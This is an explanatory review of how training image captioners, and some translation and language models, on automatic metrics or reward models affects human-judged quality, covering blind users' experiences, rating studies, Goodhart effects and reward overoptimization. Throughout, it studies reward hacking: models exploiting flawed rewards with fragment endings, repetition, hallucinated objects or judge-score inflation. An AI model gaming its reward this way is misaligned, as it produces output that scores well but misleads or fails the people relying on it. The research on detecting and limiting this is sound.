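In *Understanding Blind People's Experiences with Computer-Generated Captions of Social Media Images* (2017), MacLeod, Bennett and colleagues watched six blind or nearly blind people read 14 tweets with automatic captions. Four of the captions were completely wrong, and the researchers had warned the participants that this could happen. One tweet disputed the idea that the country's best days were over and included a photograph of Hillary Clinton walking onto a stage. Its low-confidence caption described a man doing a skateboard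 trick at night. One participant made sense of this by imagining an older man on the skateboard, and said she would probably have shared the tweet as a picture of a skateboarder. Another said, "I have to trust them because I don't have any form of reference".

The captions came from a Microsoft service, and MacLeod and colleagues don't say whether its training used CIDEr. Their study does show why a fluent, plausible error is worse for these readers than a broken sentence, which at least alerts them that something is wrong. In a follow-up experiment with 100 blind and visually impaired people, wording that stressed the chance of error made participants more likely to doubt the caption, but a standard CIDEr-trained captioner doesn't include such a warning.

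Blind people don't all want the same balance between detail and reliability. Biten and colleagues cite the MacLeod study as showing that visually impaired people prefer correctness to coverage, but Rohrbach and colleagues report it more cautiously, as showing that preferences vary. Participants in *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* (2026) accepted mistakes in convenient, everyday tasks but demanded strict accuracy for medicine. When a minor task went wrong, they often blamed their own camera angle or lighting. *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (2025) cites earlier research in which blind people noticed only about half of object detection errors.

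Generic captions cause a different problem for these users, who often want a detail that a typical description leaves out. *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports a two-week study of 20 blind and low-vision people using an application based on GPT-4o, a vision-language model. The application's descriptions averaged 2.9 out of 3 for accuracy, compared with 1.96 for an older captioning model in the team's previous study. Participants still asked follow-up questions in 68 percent of cases, typically about less obvious details or the exact text on a label. About 22 percent of the answers were wrong, including some medication doses.

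## Do people rate the optimised captions higher or lower?

Raters have mostly preferred captions trained on a metric to captions from the same model after cross-entropy training, despite the broken endings, invented objects and generic sentences. The preference is often small and doesn't grow in proportion to the score. It reversed in one experiment where people had to use the caption to pick out the right picture.

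### One captioner, several rewards

The most detailed comparison is in *Improved Image Captioning via Policy Gradient optimization of SPIDEr* (2017), by Liu, Zhu and colleagues from Google and Oxford. They used cross-entropy to train a captioner designed by Vinyals and colleagues, then trained separate copies further on different rewards. The copies had the same starting point and training images, so differences between their captions come from the reward or from chance.

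SCST gives every word of a sampled caption the same credit. Liu and colleagues estimated each word's value separately by having the model finish the caption several times from that word and averaging the rewards. For example, the program judges the word "fire" after "a red" by scoring several complete captions that begin "a red fire". A small second network predicts the baseline, as in MIXER. Training took about twice as long as cross-entropy training.

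One of the rewards combined all four n-gram metrics on the COCO leaderboard:

$$0.5\,\text{BLEU-1} + 0.5\,\text{BLEU-2} + \text{BLEU-3} + \text{BLEU-4} + \text{CIDEr} + 5\,\text{METEOR} + 2\,\text{ROUGE-L}$$

The weights keep any single metric from dominating the sum. Another reward was SPICE, which had agreed with the human judgments in the 2015 challenge far better than CIDEr.

Training on SPICE alone produced poor captions. For a photograph of a fire engine, the model wrote a caption that begins "a red double decker bus on a city street on a street" and mentions a bus four times. All four captions that Liu and colleagues print from this model are exactly 30 words long, the program's limit, so the model had apparently not learned to end a caption. Repeating an item lowers the SPICE score only slightly, and each added phrase may match something in the reference captions.

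Liu and colleagues concluded that a metric must give high scores to captions that people consider good, and only to those. SPICE gave good captions high scores, but it also gave high scores to captions that people didn't consider good. Correlations with ratings of existing captions, like those from the 2015 challenge, can easily miss this flaw, because no captioner in the challenge wrote the kind of sentence that SPICE overrates.

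Their remedy was SPIDEr, which adds SPICE and CIDEr with equal weights. SPICE is meant to keep the caption faithful to the image and CIDEr to keep it fluent. On the metrics' original scales, a typical captioner scores about 1.0 on CIDEr and 0.2 on SPICE, so CIDEr contributes most of the total.

### What the raters said

Liu and colleagues then had people rate captions for 492 randomly chosen COCO test images. The raters had worked on captioning studies before. Three of them saw each caption with its image and chose one of four labels:

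- Excellent: the caption describes the main objects, events or theme correctly, specifically and completely.
- Good: it describes most of them correctly and specifically, with minor mistakes.
- Okay: it describes some of them correctly but isn't specific to the image, and has minor mistakes.
- Bad: it misses the main content, or contains obviously hallucinated objects, activities or relationships.

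Each caption got the label that most raters chose, and the main measure was the share of captions that were "not bad" (okay or better). The scores in the table are from COCO's evaluation server, multiplied by 100.

| Training | CIDEr | METEOR | ROUGE-L | BLEU-4 | Human verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 94.7 | 25.1 | 53.1 | 29.4 | 38% not bad |
| Combined n-gram metrics | 101.3 | 25.7 | 55.0 | 33.2 | Better than cross-entropy (p = 0.003) |
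| SPIDEr | 100.0 | 25.1 | 54.4 | 32.2 | 4 points above the combined metrics (p = 0.014) |
| CIDEr only | 99.5 | 24.9 | 54.8 | 33.3 | Not rated |

The p-values come from a sign test, which counts the images on which each model's caption got the higher rating. If the combined metrics had produced captions no better than cross-entropy did, a lead as large as the observed one would occur about three times in a thousand.

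This is good evidence that training on n-gram metrics can produce captions that people rate higher. The printed examples suggest how. For an image of a man leafing through a book, the cross-entropy model wrote "a man sitting in front of a laptop computer", and the model trained on the combined metrics wrote "a man sitting in front of a book". Compared with cross-entropy, the combined metrics mainly turned bad captions into okay and good ones, while SPIDEr also produced a larger number of excellent ones.

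People preferred the SPIDEr model's captions to those of the combined-metric model, even though the SPIDEr captions scored lower on every COCO leaderboard metric. But the four-point difference amounts to only about 20 of 490 captions, and the comparison uses only one trained model per reward. Liu and colleagues attribute the advantage to SPICE's emphasis on meaning. The ratings can't confirm that, because raters saw no captions from the CIDEr-only model. Dropping BLEU, METEOR and ROUGE-L from the reward might have helped as much as adding SPICE.

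All the machine captions were far from human quality. In a preliminary check with the same scale, raters called 87 percent of 505 human captions not bad. Some of the rest had real errors, such as "A crowd of people parked near a double decker bus", but Liu and colleagues thought others were reasonable and had been rated too strictly. So a captioner could beat people on CIDEr, as in the 2015 challenge, and still be less than half as likely as they were to write an acceptable caption.

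### CIDEr by itself

In *Adversarial Semantic Alignment for Improved Image Captions*, Dognin, Melnyk and colleagues (2018) at IBM, two of whom had also co-written the SCST paper, asked people to rate captions from a purely CIDEr-trained captioner. They compared ensembles trained with cross-entropy, with CIDEr and with adversarial training. Each ensemble contained four models and chose each word by averaging their probabilities. In adversarial training, a second network, the discriminator, learned to accept human captions and to reject both machine captions and human captions attached to the wrong photograph.

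Five Mechanical Turk workers saw each image with three captions, one each from the cross-entropy, CIDEr and adversarial ensembles, and rated each caption from 1 to 5.

| Reward | CIDEr | Share of vocabulary used | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (cross-entropy) | 105.8 | 8.4% | 3.22 |
| CIDEr | 118.9 | 5.0% | 3.30 |
| Discriminator | 102.6 | 9.9% | 3.40 |
| Discriminator and CIDEr | 115.1 | 7.0% | 3.44 |

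Training on CIDEr raised the CIDEr score by 13.1 points but the mean human rating by less than 0.08 on a five-point scale. Dognin and colleagues give no margin of error for the ratings, so that increase could be due to chance. Training with the discriminator alone lowered CIDEr by 3.2 points and raised the rating by 0.18. Of these four captioners, the one with the highest CIDEr score came third in the human ratings.

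Adding CIDEr to the discriminator as a reward did help slightly, however, raising the mean rating from 3.40 to 3.44, the highest of any ensemble. Workers rated seven ensembles, including three other adversarial versions, and the rank correlation between CIDEr and the mean rating across the seven is 0.64. Dognin and colleagues also proposed a "semantic score", which compares the caption with the image itself, and described it as tracking human opinion well. Its rank correlation with the same ratings is 0.54. With only seven ensembles, neither correlation is distinguishable from zero, but the ratings give no reason to think that CIDEr tracked human opinion less well than the semantic score did.

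They repeated the test on images from a set of 269 that show objects in unexpected places. A captioner that relies on which things usually appear together does worse on such scenes. CIDEr training raised the score from 44.8 to 48.8, but the mean rating barely changed, from 3.07 to 3.10.

### Picking out the right picture

A correct caption may not help people find the picture it describes. *Discriminability objective for training descriptive captions* (2018) tested this by showing workers a caption and two similar photographs and asking which one the caption was more likely to match. Five workers judged each pair. The test used the 1,000 of 5,000 pairs for which a captioner's descriptions of the two photographs overlapped most, so the photographs were hard to tell apart in words.

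| Captions | CIDEr | At least 4 of 5 workers right | All 5 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | – | 82.4% | 57.1% |
| Cross-entropy | 122.0 | 59.1% | 44.3% |
| CIDEr | 126.0 | 56.0% | 36.0% |
| CIDEr and a small extra reward | 127.7 | 61.7% | 40.1% |
| CIDEr and a large extra reward | 114.3 | 64.6% | 44.6% |

Guessing would get at least four of five answers right in 19 percent of pairs. Training on CIDEr raised the score but made the captions less useful for this task. With 1,000 pairs, the drop from 59.1 to 56.0 percent could be due to chance, but the drop in unanimous answers, from 44.3 to 36.0 percent, is unlikely to be.

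The CIDEr-trained model described two different photographs of skiers as "a man standing on skis in the snow", while people mentioned a blue sign near a forest in one and goggles in the other. SPICE can be split into scores for objects, colours and so on, and for this captioner CIDEr training raised the object score from 36.4 to 38.4 but lowered the colour score from 11.8 to 7.2. A rater who sees one picture and one caption may not notice that the colour is missing, but someone using a caption to tell two trains apart needs it.

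The extra reward in the last two rows depends on how well a retrieval program can match the caption to its image. A small extra reward improved both CIDEr and the workers' accuracy by the four-out-of-five standard, although unanimous answers remained rarer than with cross-entropy. The researchers found that larger extra rewards made the captions less fluent. For a photograph of an aeroplane at dusk, the model trained with the large extra reward repeated the word "sunset" three times.

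### How far the machines are from people

By 2021, human captions ranked about 250th on COCO's leaderboard. *Transparent Human Evaluation for Image Captioning* (Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues, 2021) tested whether that ranking reflected caption quality, using a scoring system called THumB (Transparent Human Benchmark).

Earlier studies mostly let raters decide what makes a caption good. Kasai and colleagues wrote detailed rules and did the rating themselves. For each of 500 COCO test images, they scored one human and four machine captions in shuffled order, without knowing which was which. One annotator scored all the captions for an image, and a second checked the scores and changed them where necessary.

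Annotators gave each caption a precision score from 1 to 5 for accuracy and a recall score from 1 to 5 for how much of the important content it covers. "There is something on something" would get 5 for precision and 1 for recall. A caption that called an otter a dog would lose points for precision, but the annotators would score its recall as if it had said "otter", so that the mistake didn't count twice. The total is the average of the two scores, minus penalties for clumsy English, wordiness or disrespectful descriptions of people.

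The training details for the machine captioners are in an appendix, not in the paper's main text. Up-Down was trained only with cross-entropy, and the other three were optimised for CIDEr.

| Captions | Trained on CIDEr | CIDEr | Precision | Recall | Fluency penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | – | 111.5 | 4.82 | 4.35 | 0.019 | 4.56 |
| VinVL-large | Yes | 141.8 | 4.54 | 3.97 | 0.005 | 4.25 |
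| VinVL-base | Yes | 138.4 | 4.47 | 3.95 | 0.001 | 4.21 |
| Unified-VLP | Yes | 128.5 | 4.35 | 3.77 | 0.004 | 4.06 |
| Up-Down | No | 110.7 | 4.29 | 3.50 | 0.014 | 3.88 |

(The CIDEr scores are comparable with one another but not with those from the 2015 challenge, which used other images and references.)

CIDEr ranked the four models in the same order as the annotators did, but it underrated the human captions. The annotators rated these highest and Up-Down's lowest, yet CIDEr scored the two almost the same. VinVL-large scored 30 CIDEr points higher than the human captions, but the annotators rated its captions 0.31 points lower. The annotators' ranking was the same for precision and recall, so weighting the two differently would not change it.

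Kasai and colleagues drew replacement human captions for the 13 percent of images where the original would have scored below 4, because they wanted to represent a person making a reasonable effort. If the discarded captions had averaged 3, keeping them would have lowered the human total to about 4.35, still above the best machine's.

Two machine captions for a photograph of a burst fire hydrant differ only in the verb. "A red fire hydrant spewing water on a street" has a CIDEr score of 139.2, while the same sentence with "spraying" has 205.2. The annotators gave both captions 5 for precision but 3 for recall, because neither mentions the rainbow in the spray. The human caption does mention it and got 5 on both measures, but its CIDEr score was only 120.5. The captioners did worst when the point of the picture was something unusual. In other photographs, all four described a man beside a clothed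 dummy as two men, and none mentioned the excitement of a tennis player who had just stopped playing.

These results don't isolate the effect of CIDEr training, because the three CIDEr-trained systems also had more training data than Up-Down, and VinVL had a better object detector. Their higher ratings may come entirely from those advantages. Still, the results show that a captioner trained on CIDEr need not write inaccurate or ungrammatical captions. The CIDEr-trained systems' captions were more precise than Up-Down's and had lower fluency penalties than captions written by people.

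### Why the studies disagree

In two further comparisons, all the captioners had been trained on CIDEr. Guo and colleagues, who had counted the fragment endings, also built a version that could only choose words that continued a common phrase from the training captions. This eliminated the fragments but lowered the CIDEr score by 3.7 points. Volunteers who saw both versions' captions for 200 images preferred the one without fragments by 400 votes to 251, with 349 ties. Honda and colleagues, whose retrained captioner scored lower on CIDEr without getting visibly worse, also had workers rate a third captioner, which had the highest CIDEr score of the three, 129.1. Its ratings for correctness and fluency didn't differ significantly from the baseline's either.

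The table brings the results together. Each row compares two ways of training the same captioner.

| Study | Change in training | CIDEr | Human rating | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Cross-entropy to combined n-gram metrics | 94.7 → 101.3 | Better than 38% not bad (p = 0.003) | 492 |
| Liu and colleagues | Combined n-gram metrics to SPIDEr | 101.3 → 100.0 | 4 points more not bad (p = 0.014) | 490 |
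| Dognin and colleagues | Cross-entropy to CIDEr | 105.8 → 118.9 | 3.22 → 3.30 out of 5 | Not stated |
| Dognin and colleagues | CIDEr to discriminator and CIDEr | 118.9 → 115.1 | 3.30 → 3.44 out of 5 | Not stated |
| *Discriminability objective for training descriptive captions* | Cross-entropy to CIDEr | 122.0 → 126.0 | Right picture found by at least 4 of 5: 59.1% → 56.0% | 1,000 pairs |
| Guo and colleagues | CIDEr to CIDEr without fragments | 105.7 → 102.0 | Preferred by 400 votes to 251 | 200 |
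| Honda and colleagues | CIDEr to CIDEr with last layer retrained | 127.7 → 103.1 | Correctness 4.42 → 4.45 out of 5 | 50 |

People rated single captions higher when researchers replaced cross-entropy with a metric reward. When researchers changed a metric-trained captioner in a way that lowered CIDEr, ratings rose again or stayed about the same. CIDEr therefore seems useful for improving a captioner trained with cross-entropy, but poor for choosing among captioners that already score well.

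The studies disagree partly because they asked raters different questions. Under Liu and colleagues' definitions, a caption that "is not specific to the image" could still be rated okay. Their main measure counts okay captions as not bad, so it hardly penalises generic captions, the weakness that the picture-matching test exposes most. Different questions also led to different verdicts in the tests by Vedantam and colleagues and in the visual storytelling study. *Reinforcing an Image Caption Generator Using Off-Line Human Feedback* (2019) later simplified the question, asking six raters to judge each caption as good or bad, and trained a captioner on their ratings.

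The studies also weighted fluency differently. None of Liu and colleagues' four definitions mentions grammar, although they say in a preprint of the same paper that they told raters to consider both fluency and meaning. Kasai and colleagues deducted 0.1 points for an easily corrected slip and at least 0.5 for a broken sentence, so even a caption that breaks off could score 4.5 out of 5. Guo and colleagues' volunteers may also have been lenient, since the model that produced fragments lost only 40 percent of the votes even though about 44 percent of its captions on the full test set were broken.

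Fluency matters most for captioners trained without the end-of-sentence token in the reward, and these are largely missing from the evidence. Only Guo and colleagues say whether the reward included the token. The THumB penalties give a rough check on the finished captions. A caption with a broken sentence lost at least 0.5 points, and VinVL-large's average penalty was 0.005, so at most five of its 500 captions were broken. The captions that Liu and colleagues print from their two rated reward-trained models are all complete. The favourable ratings therefore come mostly from captioners that finish their sentences, and we can't assume they hold for systems like those of Hu and colleagues, which left half their captions unfinished.

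The design of the captioner may matter too. Rohrbach and colleagues found that CIDEr training increased hallucination in captioners with attention but not in those that summarise the whole image at once. Liu and colleagues used the latter kind, and their raters were told to call obvious hallucinations bad. The picture-matching researchers tested both kinds on 300 validation pairs. With attention, the share of pairs that at least four of five workers got right fell from 54.6 to 51.3 percent after CIDEr training. Without attention, the share was almost unchanged, at 50.3 percent before and 50.6 percent after. These differences are small enough to be chance, but they are consistent with the hallucination counts.

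## Why does a metric stop tracking human judgement once it is optimised?

After having trouble with SPICE, Liu and colleagues said a captioning metric should give good captions high scores and should give high scores only to good captions. SPICE meets only the first condition, and the second matters more in training.

A metric that breaks the first condition gives low scores to some good captions. Training then steers the model towards other captions, which may also be good, so the main harm is a loss of variety and detail. Breaking the second condition is worse, because training then steers the model towards bad captions. Liu and colleagues say CIDEr meets the first condition, but it underrated human captions in both the 2015 challenge and Kasai and colleagues' study. CIDEr can also break the second condition, since it can give high scores to captions that end in fragments.

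Correlating a metric with human ratings tests both conditions, but only on the captions in the sample. The samples used to validate CIDEr and SPICE contained hardly any fragments or endless repetitions. Reinforcement learning repeatedly samples captions for more than 100,000 images and makes the high-scoring ones more probable. If the model can produce a bad caption that scores well, training is much more likely than a validation study to find it.

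The same gap appears in the reverse task, generating images from text. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, examined HPS, a reward model whose scores correlate strongly with human preferences between images. They collected 202 pairs of generated images, each with one clean image and one with a visible structural fault. HPS scored the clean image higher in 108 pairs, or 53 percent, which is barely better than chance. The image generator produced duplicated limbs and merged objects after training on HPS, and also after training on two rewards for matching the text. Training on each reward also raised its own kind of metric while others fell, much as in Rennie and colleagues' experiment with four n-gram metrics.

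### Choosing the best of many candidates

An invented example shows how searching for a high score changes what the score means. Suppose that a caption's score is the sum of its quality, as people would judge it, and an error. The two are independent, and each follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The correlation between score and quality is then 0.71, which would be a good result for a caption metric. A program now picks the highest-scoring caption from a pool of 10 or 1,000. The table gives averages over many such pools, for this case and two others:

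| Errors | Pool | Best score | Its quality | Its error | Error's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same variance as quality | 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 50% |
| Same variance as quality | 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 | 50% |
| 1 caption in 100 gets 10 extra points | 10 | 2.93 | 0.99 | 1.94 | 66% |
| 1 caption in 100 gets 10 extra points | 1,000 | 12.13 | 1.06 | 11.06 | 91% |
| The same, and those captions are 2 points worse | 10 | 2.74 | 0.79 | 1.94 | 71% |
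| The same, and those captions are 2 points worse | 1,000 | 10.13 | −0.94 | 11.06 | 109% |

In the first case, half of the winning score is error, whatever the size of the pool. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule. When both parts follow bell curves centred on zero,

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{quality} \mid \text{score}] = \text{score} \times \frac{\text{Var}(\text{quality})}{\text{Var}(\text{quality}) + \text{Var}(\text{error})}$$

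The highest-scoring caption is worse than its score suggests, but a larger pool still raises its quality from 1.09 to 2.29.

A few very large errors change this. A pool of 10 captions usually contains none with the extra 10 points, but a pool of 1,000 contains about ten, and one of them almost always scores highest. The top score quadruples, but the caption is hardly better than the one chosen from the small pool.

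If the overrated captions are also worse than the rest, as broken sentences are, choosing from a larger pool does harm. The highest-scoring caption of 10 is clearly better than one picked at random, but the highest-scoring of 1,000 is worse. A validation study might easily miss the problem, because a sample of 100 captions has a 37 percent chance of containing no overrated ones. The metric would then look as good as in the first case.

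El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the effect of over-optimising a measure depends on the tail of the error's distribution, meaning how often extreme errors occur. They call it weak Goodhart when over-optimising is useless for the real goal, and strong Goodhart when it is harmful.

### Goodhart effects in captioning

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways optimising a measure can weaken its link to the goal: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Its examples come from public policy, teaching and weather measurement, but most of the categories also apply to captioning.

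Regressional Goodhart is the first case in the table. Manheim and Garrabrant model the metric as the goal plus random noise, so choosing a high value also means choosing favourable noise. CIDEr scored the fire hydrant caption with "spraying" far above the same caption with "spewing", although annotators rated both the same. Training on CIDEr makes a captioner more likely to use "spraying", which raises the score without making the caption better or worse. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on theoretical problems of AI, calls it the easiest kind to beat, by using Bayes' theorem to discount high scores. In the first case above, discounting would halve every score, which gives the right expectation of quality but doesn't change which caption ranks highest.

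In extremal Goodhart, optimisation moves into a region where the old relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. *Embedded Agency* compares regressional Goodhart to interpolating within known data and extremal Goodhart to extrapolating beyond it. Among complete sentences written by people, more shared n-grams usually mean more correct content. When a model adds "in the" to the end of a finished sentence, the number of shared n-grams rises without any gain in correct content. The repetitive captions from training on SPICE are another example, since SPICE had worked well on sentences of ordinary length.

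Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes a measure in a way that bypasses whatever normally links it to the goal. People usually write "bench" because there is a bench in the picture, which also makes the caption accurate. A captioner can also write "bench" because the word often follows "sitting on a". The word then doesn't depend on the picture, but CIDEr still rewards it if a reference caption contains it. This is one way to understand why captioners hallucinate objects.

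Adversarial Goodhart requires another party with goals of its own. Manheim and Garrabrant mention the story of a bounty on cobras in colonial India, which supposedly led people to breed them. A captioner trained with SCST has no such goals and is only updated along the gradient, so the category better fits researchers competing on a leaderboard. Systems that leave the end token out of the reward tend to rank higher there, whether or not anyone intends it.

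### A measured rise and fall

Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied how true quality changes as a proxy, the score used in training, goes up. They used language models that follow written instructions, not captioners. Their proxies were reward models, which are networks trained to predict which of two answers a judge prefers.

Human ratings at every stage would have cost too much, so the researchers replaced the human judge with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's labels for 100,000 pairs of answers. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, using both reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, which picks the highest-scoring of n answers. Finally, they scored the results with the gold model.

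They measured the amount of optimisation by how far the optimised model $\pi$ had drifted from the starting model $\pi_0$, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_w \pi(w) \log \frac{\pi(w)}{\pi_0(w)}$$

The KL divergence of the optimised model from the original is the average, over the optimised model's outputs, of the logarithm of the ratio of each output's new probability to its old one. For best-of-n sampling it equals $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is 1.4 for 10 candidates and 5.9 for 1,000.

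The proxy score kept rising with drift, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. With $d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}}$, the gold score $R$ closely followed these two curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy and differ between the two methods. Setting the derivative to zero gives a peak at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ for best-of-n sampling and at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ for reinforcement learning. The best-of-n curve returns to the starting quality at twice the distance of its peak, and the reinforcement learning curve at $e \approx 2.7$ times the distance of its own. The researchers fitted the best-of-n formula to data for up to 1,000 candidates, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

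The score fell less when the proxy model was larger or had more training data. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were close to useless. A larger language model started with a higher score, but its score peaked at nearly the same drift as a smaller model's.

Gao and colleagues connect the two constants to different kinds of Goodhart effect. Regressional Goodhart reduces $\alpha$, so each step improves quality less than the proxy indicates. It can't make quality fall, because quality always increases with the score when regressional Goodhart is the only effect. They attribute the fall, and so most of $\beta$, to extremal Goodhart.

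*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports a similar rise and fall in methods that learn from human preferences without a separate reward model. The reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods, with GPT-4 as the judge. A simple quadratic in $d$ fits about as well, so the rise and fall is better established than the exact formula.

The curve is at best an analogy for captioning, because CIDEr is a fixed formula rather than a network fitted to preferences, and the curve's gold score came from a model rather than from people. The human ratings of captioners mostly compare one version before training on a metric with one version after it, and two points can't show a peak. If ratings rise slightly while CIDEr rises a lot, the ratings could still be improving or could have already peaked and started to fall.

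### Does a penalty for drifting prevent the fall?

If quality falls when a model drifts too far from the starting model, one remedy is to penalise the drift. Training then maximises the average reward minus a weighted KL divergence between the two models. This penalty is common when training language models, but standard SCST omits it.

Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked like stopping training early. Training ended with less drift, but the penalty did not improve the gold score at any given amount of drift. They warned that this result might depend on their settings.

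*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyses the penalty on drift mathematically, treating the reward as true quality plus error. If both have light tails, meaning extreme values are very rare, and the error is independent of quality, the penalty works. Gradually relaxing it then lets quality rise without limit, provided quality has no upper limit. If the error has a heavy tail, the model can get a huge average reward with almost no drift and no gain in quality.

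Suppose that the chance of a reward above $t$ is $1/t^2$. Rewards above 100 then occur once in 10,000 outputs. A model that produces them once in 100 outputs raises its average reward by about 2, with a drift of 0.036. If it instead raises the share of rewards above 10,000 from one in 100 million to one in 10,000, the average also rises by about 2, but the drift is only 0.0008. Rarer and more extreme errors therefore produce the same gain with less drift. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found mostly light tails, though they doubt that real errors are independent of quality.

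Their worst case can't happen with CIDEr-D because its scores are bounded. They never exceed 10, and good captioners average a little over 1. The bound rules out unlimited gains from error, but it doesn't prevent captions that end in fragments. The guarantee for light-tailed error doesn't cover those captions either, because the error in their scores comes with lower quality.

The penalty also does little to preserve variety. *ARMOR* (2026) points out that this form of KL divergence penalises outputs that the starting model would rarely produce, but not the loss of outputs that it would. If a captioner drops captions that made up half of the starting model's probability and keeps the rest in proportion, the divergence is only log 2, or about 0.69. It is the same whichever half the captioner drops, even if that half contains all the specific words.

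Recent experiments disagree about how much the KL penalty helps. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained three language models on scores from judge models of four sizes. When the judges scored without reasoning first, the scores they gave rose towards the maximum of 9, while a stronger judge's scores eventually fell. Using larger judges delayed the fall, and adding a KL penalty didn't prevent it.

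Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) had more success with it in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They also tested a different penalty, on the size of the gradient. This penalty favours solutions where small changes to the model hardly affect the reward. The first row shows the percentage of answers preferred to a reference answer, and the other rows show the percentage of maths problems solved.

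| Task and source of reward | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General instructions, learned reward | 26.3 | 44.2 | 52.8 | 59.2 |
| School maths, small judge model | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |
| School maths, fixed rules | 3.0 | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |

The KL penalty prevented a collapse when the reward came from a weak judge, but it limited the model's improvement when the reward came from a more reliable source, fixed rules that check the answer and its format. The last row comes from a smaller model than the second, so only comparisons within a row are fair.

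The safe amount of drift seems to depend on how much is known about people's preferences. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that with $M$ comparisons and a drift of at most $K$, the gain in true reward is at most roughly proportional to $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$. Drifting much further than $\log M$ therefore can't raise this limit. In their experiments, with a 70-billion-parameter model as the judge, the best gain grew with $\sqrt{\log M}$, as predicted. This growth is slow, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40 percent. The formula doesn't apply directly to CIDEr, which learns nothing from comparisons, but it shows why penalising drift can't do much on its own. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) says that limiting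 drift "does not repair the proxy itself".

### Does the reward matter at all?

The explanations so far assume that the model learns from the reward, including its flaws, but research on machine translation suggested that some of the gain has little to do with the reward. In *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2020) found that training a translation model with reinforcement learning mostly raised the probability of words that were already probable. Giving every translation the same reward improved the translations about as much as using a real reward. They concluded that reinforcement learning probably helps only where the model is already close to the right answer.

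Adding a constant to every reward has no average effect on training, but a constant reward still changes the model because each update makes the sampled translation more probable. The updates shrink as the model becomes more certain, so it tends to settle where a few words hold most of the probability.

Kiegeland and Kreutzer replied in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (2021). They tested more settings, including adapting a translation model to a different kind of text, and found that exploration and reward scaling both made an important difference. They present their results as evidence against the claim that gains come from the shape of the model's probabilities rather than the reward.

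In captioning, the choice of reward matters, though it would hardly matter if sharpening were the only effect of training. Rennie and colleagues' captioner lost 10 CIDEr points when they trained it on METEOR and gained 15 when they trained it on CIDEr. Liu and colleagues' captioner scored 34.6 on BLEU-4 and 96.6 on CIDEr when they trained it on BLEU-4 alone, and 33.3 and 99.5 when they trained it on CIDEr. Sharpening also doesn't explain why fragment endings depend on whether the reward counts the end token.

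Greedy decoding also shows that training on CIDEr did more than exaggerate the existing differences between words. Exaggeration alone would have left the most probable word at each step unchanged, and therefore the greedy caption too, but training raised the score of greedy captions by 15 points. That is about five times the original model's gain from beam search, which finds more probable captions without further training.

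Other results fit both explanations. After SCST, captioners use fewer words, repeat themselves across samples and assign much higher probabilities to the words they choose. Sharpening would cause all of these changes, but so would learning from the reward, which also favours putting all the probability on one caption.

A captioner trained with cross-entropy sometimes writes nonsense, and raters might prefer a sharpened model simply because it does this less often. The human ratings can't rule this out, because none of the rating studies included a captioner trained on an uninformative reward. A constant reward wouldn't work with SCST, because the sampled and greedy captions would score the same and the model would never change. Random scores would be a better control. If people liked the resulting captions as much as those from CIDEr training, the improvement in ratings would not be due to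 CIDEr.

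## What happened when translation, summarisation and audio captioning were trained on their metrics?

Broken endings may occur only because captions are short or because CIDEr gives rare phrases a large weight. Translation and summarisation also have metrics that compare a machine's text with a human reference, and researchers have trained models on them in much the same way. If this kind of training causes the broken endings, similar faults should appear in those tasks.

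### Google's translation system

*Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) describes the neural network behind Google's translation service. The researchers trained it with cross-entropy until it stopped improving, then with reinforcement learning. The reward was GLEU, a variant of BLEU for single sentences, which counts matching 1- to 4-grams and takes the lower of precision and recall. The baseline was the average reward of 15 sampled translations. The researchers also kept the cross-entropy objective with a small weight, typically 0.017, to stabilise training.

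Averaged over eight models, BLEU rose from 38.95 to 39.92 for English to French. For English to German it slipped from 24.67 to 24.60, although it had risen by about 0.4 on the development sentences. The researchers then combined eight models into an ensemble and had bilingual raters score 500 English–French examples from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect):

| Translation | BLEU | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|
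| Older phrase-based system | 37.0 | 3.87 |
| Neural ensemble, cross-entropy | 40.35 | 4.46 |
| Neural ensemble, reinforcement learning | 41.16 | 4.44 |
| Human | – | 4.82 |

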